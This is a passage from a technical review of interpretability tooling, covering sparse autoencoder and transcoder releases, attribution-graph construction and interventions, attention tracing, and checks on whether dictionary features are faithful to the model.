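| Qwen3.8-27B | All | TopK SAE, code only | 41k | 2026 |

Feature counts are rounded, and those for SAEs and per-layer transcoders are per layer. CC-BY-4.0 allows commercial use if the user credits the source. Where the table has a dash or no licence, users should check the download page. The language model's own licence also applies.

### The software

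SAELens, developed by David Chanin at the non-profit Decode Research, is a library for training SAEs and loading published ones. A user gives it the name of a release and a layer, and it downloads the matching SAE. It can also train most common SAE types, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an addition that generates data from 16,000 artificial features. Because the correct features are known, a researcher can test a training method on this data before spending money on a real model.

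CLTs need different software, such as CLT-Forge, because their decoders rarely fit on one processor. The research group EleutherAI has a similar library, clt-training. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) recommends it for groups with few processors.

The nnsight library lets researchers read or change the activations of an open-weight model while it runs. Neuronpedia uses nnsight for Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

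Johnny Lin, the creator of Neuronpedia, released a faster alternative called interp-engine on 31 August 2026. It runs on vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, and gives access to 34 points in a model, while standard vLLM exposes only the residual stream. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine generated a response about seven times as fast. Lin's team also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools. A faster engine reduces the time needed to collect activations and run many experiments.

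#### circuit-tracer

circuit-tracer computes attribution graphs, displays them for annotation, and lets users change features to see how the output responds. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote it with mentors at Anthropic. It doesn't train dictionaries, and it needs one for every feed-forward network in the model.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had reached only two billion. The library saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models.

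Most of the later changes widened the choice of models and dictionaries. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, version 0.2.0 added support for CLTs in August 2025. Version 0.3.0, in January 2026, added support for nnsight and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. Version 0.4.0, in February, let users trace influence back from any direction, such as the difference between two candidate answers. Version 0.5.0, in April, added TopK transcoders, including a set that Meta researchers trained for Llama 3 8B. The nnsight option, which Gemma 3 requires, is still experimental, and it is slower and uses more memory than the default.

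Until version 0.3.1, released on 14 January 2026, a bug caused the library to leave out the skip connection when it computed error nodes, which made them too large. Graphs made with earlier versions using skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 3 should be redrawn before anyone relies on them.

#### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets people explore dictionaries without installing anything. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely, usually with a label written by a language model. Users can search the labels by meaning, or enter a passage to see which features it activates. They can also amplify or suppress features in some models and download the underlying data. The site has more than 64 million features for Gemma Scope 2 alone.

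The site also generates attribution graphs for several models, including Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and some Gemma 3 models. Some of the models it lists have no sparse dictionary, because the site also hosts other tools, such as Jacobian lenses and models that translate activations into text.

### Choosing by task

One residual-stream SAE is usually enough to find or adjust a single concept. For Gemma 3, a sensible starting point is an SAE with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on each token. The quickest way to find a candidate feature is to search the labels on Neuronpedia. If the labels don't help, a researcher can collect examples with and without the concept, run both sets through the SAE and rank the features by the difference in their average activation.

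*Qwen-Scope* gives an example of what to do with a candidate feature. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and a feature for Chinese text was highly active on the response. Subtracting a multiple of that feature's direction from the residual stream removed the Chinese and kept the intended English answer. This is one selected case, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. For researchers with labelled examples, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, is also worth trying and takes much less compute to train than a dictionary. McDougall and colleagues still list the comparison between SAEs and simple methods like probes as an open problem.

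Tracing a multi-step answer requires transcoders at every layer, which rules out Qwen-Scope. Gemma 2 2B is the easiest model to start with, because Neuronpedia can graph the same prompt using either per-layer transcoders or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Features that matter in only one of the two graphs deserve more suspicion. Hanna and colleagues used this model to reproduce a known two-step lookup, in which the model identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas, then names Austin as its capital.

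If the small model can't do the task, the largest options with transcoders are Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. For Gemma 3 27B, the narrower transcoders are more practical. The model has 62 layers and a 5,376-dimensional residual stream, so a set with 262,000 features per layer has about 175 billion weights, while one with 16,000 has about 11 billion, not counting skip connections. Short prompts are also more practical, because the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length.

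These graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. To help answer that, Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also break attention into sparse features, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Lin and colleagues explain that the graphs made with this method show which features led the model to attend from one position to another.

Gemma Scope 2 is the clear choice for comparing a base model with its chat version. Qwen-Scope covers six base models and one chat model, but not both versions of any one model. McDougall and colleagues made each Gemma Scope 2 chat SAE by further training the matching base SAE on conversations, with responses generated by the Gemma models. Feature 500 in the chat SAE therefore started out identical to feature 500 in the base SAE, so a researcher can look for the features that changed most.

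Some of these changes may come from the different training texts rather than the models themselves. One check is to run both models on the same passages and feed their activations through the same SAE, so that only the model varies. The shared starting point could also hide concepts that only the chat model has, if the extra training left no feature free to represent them.

### The gap in size

Gemma 3 27B appears to be the largest model with a public transcoder for every layer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). That is about 100 times as many as Gemma 3 27B has. The download takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Kimi K3 came just behind the best proprietary models of the time on many benchmarks, so the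 open-weight models closest to the frontier are much larger than the models that public transcoders cover.

The gap in model size is smaller when SAEs cover fewer layers. The largest model in Qwen-Scope has an SAE at every layer and 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3. DeepSeek-R1 has an SAE at only one layer, but it has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3. Goodfire has also collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model.

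A model's parameter count can also overstate how large its SAEs need to be, because adding experts doesn't widen the residual stream. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B, but it has 40 layers instead of 64 and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions instead of 5,120. With 16 features per dimension, SAEs for every layer would have about 5 billion weights in total for the 35B model and 54 billion for the 27B model. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a model with many experts could need more features. The Qwen team released SAEs four times as wide for its mixture-of-experts models to capture finer detail.

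## Building and reading an attribution graph

A researcher who has a model and a transcoder for each of its layers can trace how the model produced one token of an answer. The trace is a hypothesis, which the researcher tests by changing features in the original model and measuring the effect on its output. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then finds its capital, or has memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

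### Swapping in the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues describe the full method, which begins by replacing the output of every feed-forward network with the transcoders' reconstruction of it, leaving the attention heads unchanged. This replacement model can run by itself, but its errors accumulate. An inaccurate reconstruction in one layer changes the input to the next layer's transcoder, and the transcoders were trained only on the original model's activations. Even with the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original only half the time, so a graph of it would often explain a different prediction from the original's.

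The next step puts back what the transcoders missed. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records an error for every layer and token:

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the true output of the feed-forward network and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the reconstruction. Adding the errors back as constants makes every activation match the original on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point on a curve and gets worse further away. In the graph, each error becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where it came from.

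### Why freezing makes the effects linear

The aim is to split the input to each feature into contributions that add up to it. Transcoders already make this possible for the feed-forward networks, but attention and normalisation are still obstacles. An attention head uses the contents of the residual stream to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size before it enters a layer.

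If a feature on the word "Dallas" became twice as strong, it would add twice as much to the vector that an attention head carries to the end of the prompt. But it would also change how much attention the head paid to "Dallas" and the divisor used in normalisation, so the total effect would not simply double.

The researcher therefore records the attention weights and divisors from the original run and treats them as constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes doing this in code by detaching those values so that gradients do not flow through them. A head then multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. Doubling the "Dallas" feature now exactly doubles its direct effect on any later feature's score. Each feature still has its own nonlinear threshold, but the edges measure effects on the score before the threshold,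 so the threshold doesn't affect the sum.

### Computing the edges

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of source strength raises the target's score. No single parameter in the model stores this weight. It is the sum of all the frozen routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, whether they run straight along the residual stream or pass through attention heads. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features write to many layers, it is

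$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

The source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ combines all the frozen routes between layer $\ell$ and the target. For a per-layer transcoder, the formula has only the $\ell = \ell_s$ term. Edges from error nodes and prompt tokens use the same formula without a feature strength.

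An example with invented numbers shows how the edges add up. A "Texas" feature has a strength of 4.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. A "say a capital" feature contributes 0.7, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total input to "say Austin" is 3.2, of which the error node's 0.5, or 16%, is unexplained.

One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives the weights of all the edges into a target, so a program doesn't have to follow every route separately. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability.

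### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the invented example, the edges into "say Austin" become 0.625 for "Texas", 0.219 for "say a capital" and 0.156 for the error node. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, then $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

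$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, to make graphs readable without losing important paths.

The same influence values are used to calculate two scores for the quality of a graph. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight for influential nodes.

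An error near the start of a long chain lowers the replacement score for the whole chain, but it lowers the completeness score only through the node where it enters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all the input to the output "Austin" comes from "say Austin", a quarter of the input to "Texas" is error, and "say a capital" has no error in its input. The replacement score is then 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.219, or 0.69. The completeness score is higher because most of each node's immediate input is explained.

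This is one reason CLTs do better on the replacement score. The 18-layer model continues the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, a CLT with 10 million features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. The near-duplicate features in per-layer transcoders also make paths longer. In an analogy about capital cities, paths averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT, though the CLT's shorter paths may skip steps that the original model takes.

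Pruning lowers the scores further because removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, it had the following effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The scores are most useful for comparing dictionaries with the same number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's relatively high replacement score in the ByteDance experiments to its larger number of active features, which created more paths for influence. Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't measure how well the replacement model works without error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats it as a measure of reconstruction, and assesses replacement by comparing the whole replacement model's predictions with the original model's.

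### Grouping the features

A pruned graph is still hard to read, partly because several features often play the same role. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one unit, a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, such as by clustering features with similar decoder vectors, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

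Researchers can't avoid this work by looking for a single feature that produces a given word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features more specific.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues read the texts that most strongly activated each feature and grouped the features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through "Texas". The graph suggests that the model both reasons in two steps and uses a more direct association.

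Grouping by hand leaves room for wishful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the tests have to take place in the original. With per-layer transcoders, the researcher changes the feature strengths from $z$ to $z'$ and adds the difference to the feed-forward network's output while the model runs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) gives the amount to add as

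$$W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

In the invented example, setting "Texas" to zero should reduce the input to "say Austin" from 3.2 to 1.2. Setting it to −4.0, the opposite of its original strength, should reduce the input to −0.8 and switch "say Austin" off. "Say a capital" doesn't depend on "Texas", so it should stay active, and the model should still name a capital, though probably not Austin. Replacing "Texas" with features for another state should make the model name that state's capital.

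The published experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku largely matched these expectations. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

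To find features for California, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some places outside the US needed a stronger intervention. The swap is the best evidence for the two-step explanation, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the change to "Sacramento".

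With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to lower the scores of the features it directly promotes, because the graph's edges come from the same arithmetic. That result is not very informative. A better test is whether the effect continues through later features to the output, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the output as the most important evidence. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, because researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original strength to change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues usually report results for the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

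Intervening on CLT features is more complicated. A feature that reads at layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but some of the change in layer 3 may already follow from the change in layer 2. Adding the feature's vector at both layers would count that part twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They calculate the altered feed-forward outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model compute its own outputs only after the last layer in the range. circuit-tracer supports this method, but its default is iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range. This captures more indirect effects, but repeated encoding and decoding can compound errors.

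Ameisen and colleagues also removed, one at a time, every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers after it but much worse many layers later.

### What the graphs found, and how often they helped

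Addition is a useful test case because researchers can check a feature on every possible input. Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Adding 9 to 9 for the last digit and keeping the original tens digit could explain the 98, but this explanation is incomplete because adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92, not 91.

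The graphs also showed planning in poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" instead. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other poems, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

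The published examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is their own judgement, not the result of a formal test, and applies to one model and a dictionary of 30 million features. It is still the most useful figure for anyone planning to use the method, because the examples alone would suggest a much higher success rate. Outside replication has been encouraging but limited. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that CLTs again uncovered interesting structure, and it found hints that different dictionaries may break down a mechanism differently.

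Some graphs fail because error nodes hide the important steps. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Some attribution graphs fail because the explanation depends on a feature that is not active. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The graph of a question about Michael Jordan omits these features because it shows only active ones. Researchers found them by comparing the question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only when someone already suspects what to compare.

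### What frozen attention hides

A graph with frozen attention leaves out why a head attended to one token and not another, which in some prompts is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found it.

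Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

### Tracing queries and keys

An attention head compares a query from the token that is reading with a key from each token it could read. The resulting scores determine where the head attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each score down into pairs of features. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, then

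$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Expanding an attention head's score for a pair of tokens gives a term $a_i a_j v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$ for each pair of active features, where feature $i$ is active at the reading token and feature $j$ at the token being read. Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' strengths, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. Each term shows how much that pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, so researchers look mainly at the largest terms.

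They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that the edges pass through the original feed-forward networks again, so their effects are no longer linear and may be specific to one prompt.

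On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of about 3–10% of the heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Freezing the attention of the other heads reduced the number they needed to change by more than half, probably because those heads otherwise compensated.

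For the question about the war, the heads attended to an option where "correct answer" features were active. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model had identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid some of the inputs that came from other tokens.

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did so when the colour clashed. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished true sums from false ones. Ordinary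 attribution graphs would miss this mechanism, because the difference between a match and a clash lies in which heads carry the information.

Query-key tracing explains an individual attention score better than it explains the final attention pattern. How much a head attends to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores, so it may attend to one token because the others score low. Kamath and colleagues can see the negative contributions but have to search for the important ones by hand.

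### Replacing attention with sparse features

The OpenMOSS team takes a different approach and replaces the attention layers too. One reason is that a single behaviour may be spread across several heads, just as a concept may be spread across several neurons. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a substitute called Lorsa, which breaks an attention layer into many simpler units, only a few of them active at a time. Lorsa recovered cleaner versions of several known types of head, including induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern as Haiku does with "Aunt Sally".

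Combining Lorsa with transcoders gives what OpenMOSS calls a complete replacement model. In an early test on a two-layer transformer, described in the paper's 2025 version, the combination produced a clear graph of induction, but the transformer was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

The Qwen3-1.7B graphs that Neuronpedia has offered since April 2026 are of this kind, and they include a new version of the Dallas example. Lin and colleagues explain that attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

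Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model, and Anthropic's experience suggests that scaling the approach may be difficult. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes its results with attention replacement layers as "always somewhat messy". The researchers thought poorly optimised training was the most likely cause. They also had trouble handling large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear numerical measure for comparing designs.

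Another option is to train the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). Compared with ordinary GPT-2, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention behind an edge. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the resulting explanation applies to the retrained model and may not apply to the original. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single run of the original model to identify the small parts of each vector that caused a head to attend to a token, without retraining or replacing the model.

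### Beyond text

The basic algorithm also works on models that take both images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a transcoder for every feed-forward network, adds the usual error nodes, and uses attention visualisations to help interpret the features.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, where the training settings did not transfer well between models. With the same sparsity penalty, the image transcoders had 137 to 584 active features per token on FLUX.1[dev], but 867 to 2,986 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Feature strengths were about ten times smaller in the second model, so the penalty had less effect. Graphs with that many active features would be larger and harder to read, so anyone moving the method to a new model will probably need to tune the penalty again.

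## Checking whether features and graphs are faithful to the model

An attribution graph can be no more accurate than the dictionary it is built from, and a dictionary can score well on standard metrics while misrepresenting the model. Researchers have developed several checks for this problem, but they have run most of them on SAEs rather than transcoders, so many of the results apply to attribution graphs only indirectly. The main exception is a test of whether cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) leave out steps in the model's computation.

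### What the reconstruction leaves out

The first check is to splice the reconstruction into the running model and see how much the prediction loss rises. Researchers often convert the rise into a share of loss recovered, the measure on which the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{dict}}{L_{zero} - L_{orig}}$$

Here $L_{orig}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{dict}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. The rise in loss, $L_{dict} - L_{orig}$, is more informative than the percentage of loss recovered. For example, if the three losses were 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the dictionary would recover 97.5% of the loss, but the rise of 0.2 would mean that the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before.

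A small average rise can also hide the loss of a particular kind of information. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained one linear probe on the model's activations and another on an SAE's reconstruction of them. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

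Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.0018 on new prompts similar to the training prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The probe on the original activations had scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar kinds, so the chance of ranking a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. The reconstruction error evidently contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

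Some of this loss is avoidable. The gap on unfamiliar prompts narrowed to 0.039 after the team trained the SAE further on conversations. Attribution graphs show the missing part as error nodes. A dictionary with a larger error doesn't necessarily have worse features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

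### Whether a second training run finds the same features

If a dictionary lists the features that a model really uses, training the dictionary again should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on a feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

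They then paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the others.

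Some features that appeared in only one run were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy. A single training run therefore probably misses many interpretable features. Agreement between runs fell as Paulo and Belrose added more features or let more of them be active at once. This is a concern for frontier models, which are likely to need more features.

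Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection, released for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. If SAEs for neighbouring layers contain similar features, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the instability is less damaging than these figures suggest. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and smaller dictionaries.

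Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Removing stable features harmed the predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

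Two runs can also capture the same information but divide it differently among features. If several concepts lie in one plane, many sets of directions can describe that plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 100 features, 20 of them in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries consistently captured the plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space. This explanation may not apply to every unstable feature, but it suggests that researchers should sometimes interpret features as a group instead of one at a time.

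More training only partly solves the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In SAEs with the older L1 penalty, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. A better option may be to pool features from several runs and build a new dictionary from those that recur most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

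### When a narrower feature takes over

In a wide dictionary, a general feature may split into narrower ones, or absorption may leave gaps in it, as when "punctuation" stops responding to commas. The arithmetic of the sparsity penalty shows why. Suppose that "punctuation" and "comma" are perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length one, and that the activation for a comma is $p + c$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction gives both features a strength of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. Now tilt the comma feature's direction towards $p$, so that it contributes $c + \delta p$, and let the punctuation feature supply the remaining $(1-\delta)p$. The sum is still exactly $p + c$, but the total penalty becomes

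$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 when $\delta$ is 0 to about 1.41 when $\delta$ is 1 and the punctuation feature is inactive on commas. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that when a narrower feature occurs only alongside a general one, reconstruction can remain perfect at every degree of absorption while the sparsity penalty falls.

Neither of the usual training measures can reveal this fault, because reconstruction stays the same and sparsity improves. To find it, a user needs labelled examples of the general concept. The user picks out the examples on which the general feature is inactive, then checks whether a narrower feature active there points partly in the general feature's direction. The check is easiest for concepts with clear definitions, such as the first letter of a word. It is harder for a concept like deception, but it matters more there,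 because an alarm based on one feature could miss the cases that have their own narrower feature.

Matryoshka SAEs are the main remedy for absorption. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic about SAEs overall but considered Matryoshka SAEs one of the more hopeful developments. It is unclear how much absorption affects the dictionaries used for circuits. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their SAEs for feed-forward networks, but researchers had mostly used the test for absorption on the residual stream, and it may not work well elsewhere.

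### Controls with random weights

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models unable to predict text. They trained SAEs on the models' activations and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. They scored each label by having the language model use it to judge which tokens activated the feature.

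In many settings, the labels and reconstructions for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the label scores fell to about chance, as they should have. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. A high average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something a large model learned.

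A likely reason is that even a random network gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, and the feature's label will be accurate but will describe the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

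Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite this result, and Heap and colleagues say that some clearly reflect learned computation. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability distinguishes trained models from random ones. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the large share of stable features disappeared. Label scores could still be high, so comparing two SAE training runs can reveal a problem even when the labels look good.

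Another control randomises the dictionary instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAE weights frozen at random values. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions change but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

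| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
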